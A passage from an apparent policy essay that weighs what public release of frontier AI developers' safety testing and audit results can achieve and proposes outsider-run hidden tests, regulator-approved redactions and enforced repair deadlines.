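Publishing could also put careful developers at a competitive disadvantage, because a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes what it finds may look more dangerous than a rival that barely tested. Requiring everyone to run the same minimum tests would remove most of that disadvantage. Some large developers seem to accept common requirements for audits. OpenAI has backed a provision of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest AI companies to undergo independent audits,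 according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company may sincerely want such a requirement and also expect it to burden its rivals.

### Where publication should help, and where it shouldn't

Publication will very likely lead developers to produce more complete documents and release them on time more often. Criticism and ratings have already had this effect without any legal penalty, and an attorney general can easily prove that a document is missing. Publication will probably also speed up cheap repairs to faults that outsiders can retest after the developer claims to have fixed them, such as a model's vulnerability to hidden instructions. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii all improved their face analysis software under roughly these conditions.

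The effect of publication on security and internal controls is less certain. Developers know how to improve many of these, but the public can't easily check whether they have. Publication could help if an independent auditor names specific failures and returns to see whether the developer has fixed them. Without the second visit, a developer could satisfy readers with a plausible plan that it never carries out.

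Publication alone is unlikely to make a developer hold back a valuable model or solve a problem that has no known remedy. The commercial reward for release is large, the fines are small and the people most at risk are often not customers. Publication can do little for models that a developer uses only internally, because under present laws the public sees almost nothing about them. It could also do harm, mainly if developers respond by testing less. The chance of harm is hard to estimate, but it is greater where developers can choose their own tests.

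These predictions suggest a design in which outsiders choose and run some of the tests, using scenarios that the developer has not seen. Each public report would list the tests, the number of runs, the main results and anything important that nobody tested. A regulator would see the full version, and every redaction would need its approval. The regulator would also publish the main findings about internal models, perhaps after a delay if there was a security risk.

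Each serious finding would come with a repair deadline and a follow-up test, and a developer that missed the deadline would face a restriction on the model or a penalty large enough to matter. OSHA's press releases were similarly backed by inspections and fines. A public safety grade for each company would be less useful, because there are few developers and their scores depend heavily on the assessment method.

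Researchers could start testing these predictions before the first Illinois audits in 2028. Before and after each state law takes effect, they could run the same hidden tests on models from developers the law covers in full and from developers below the $500 million threshold. There may be too few companies near the threshold for a firm answer, but this comparison won't be possible once every developer publishes the same reports.
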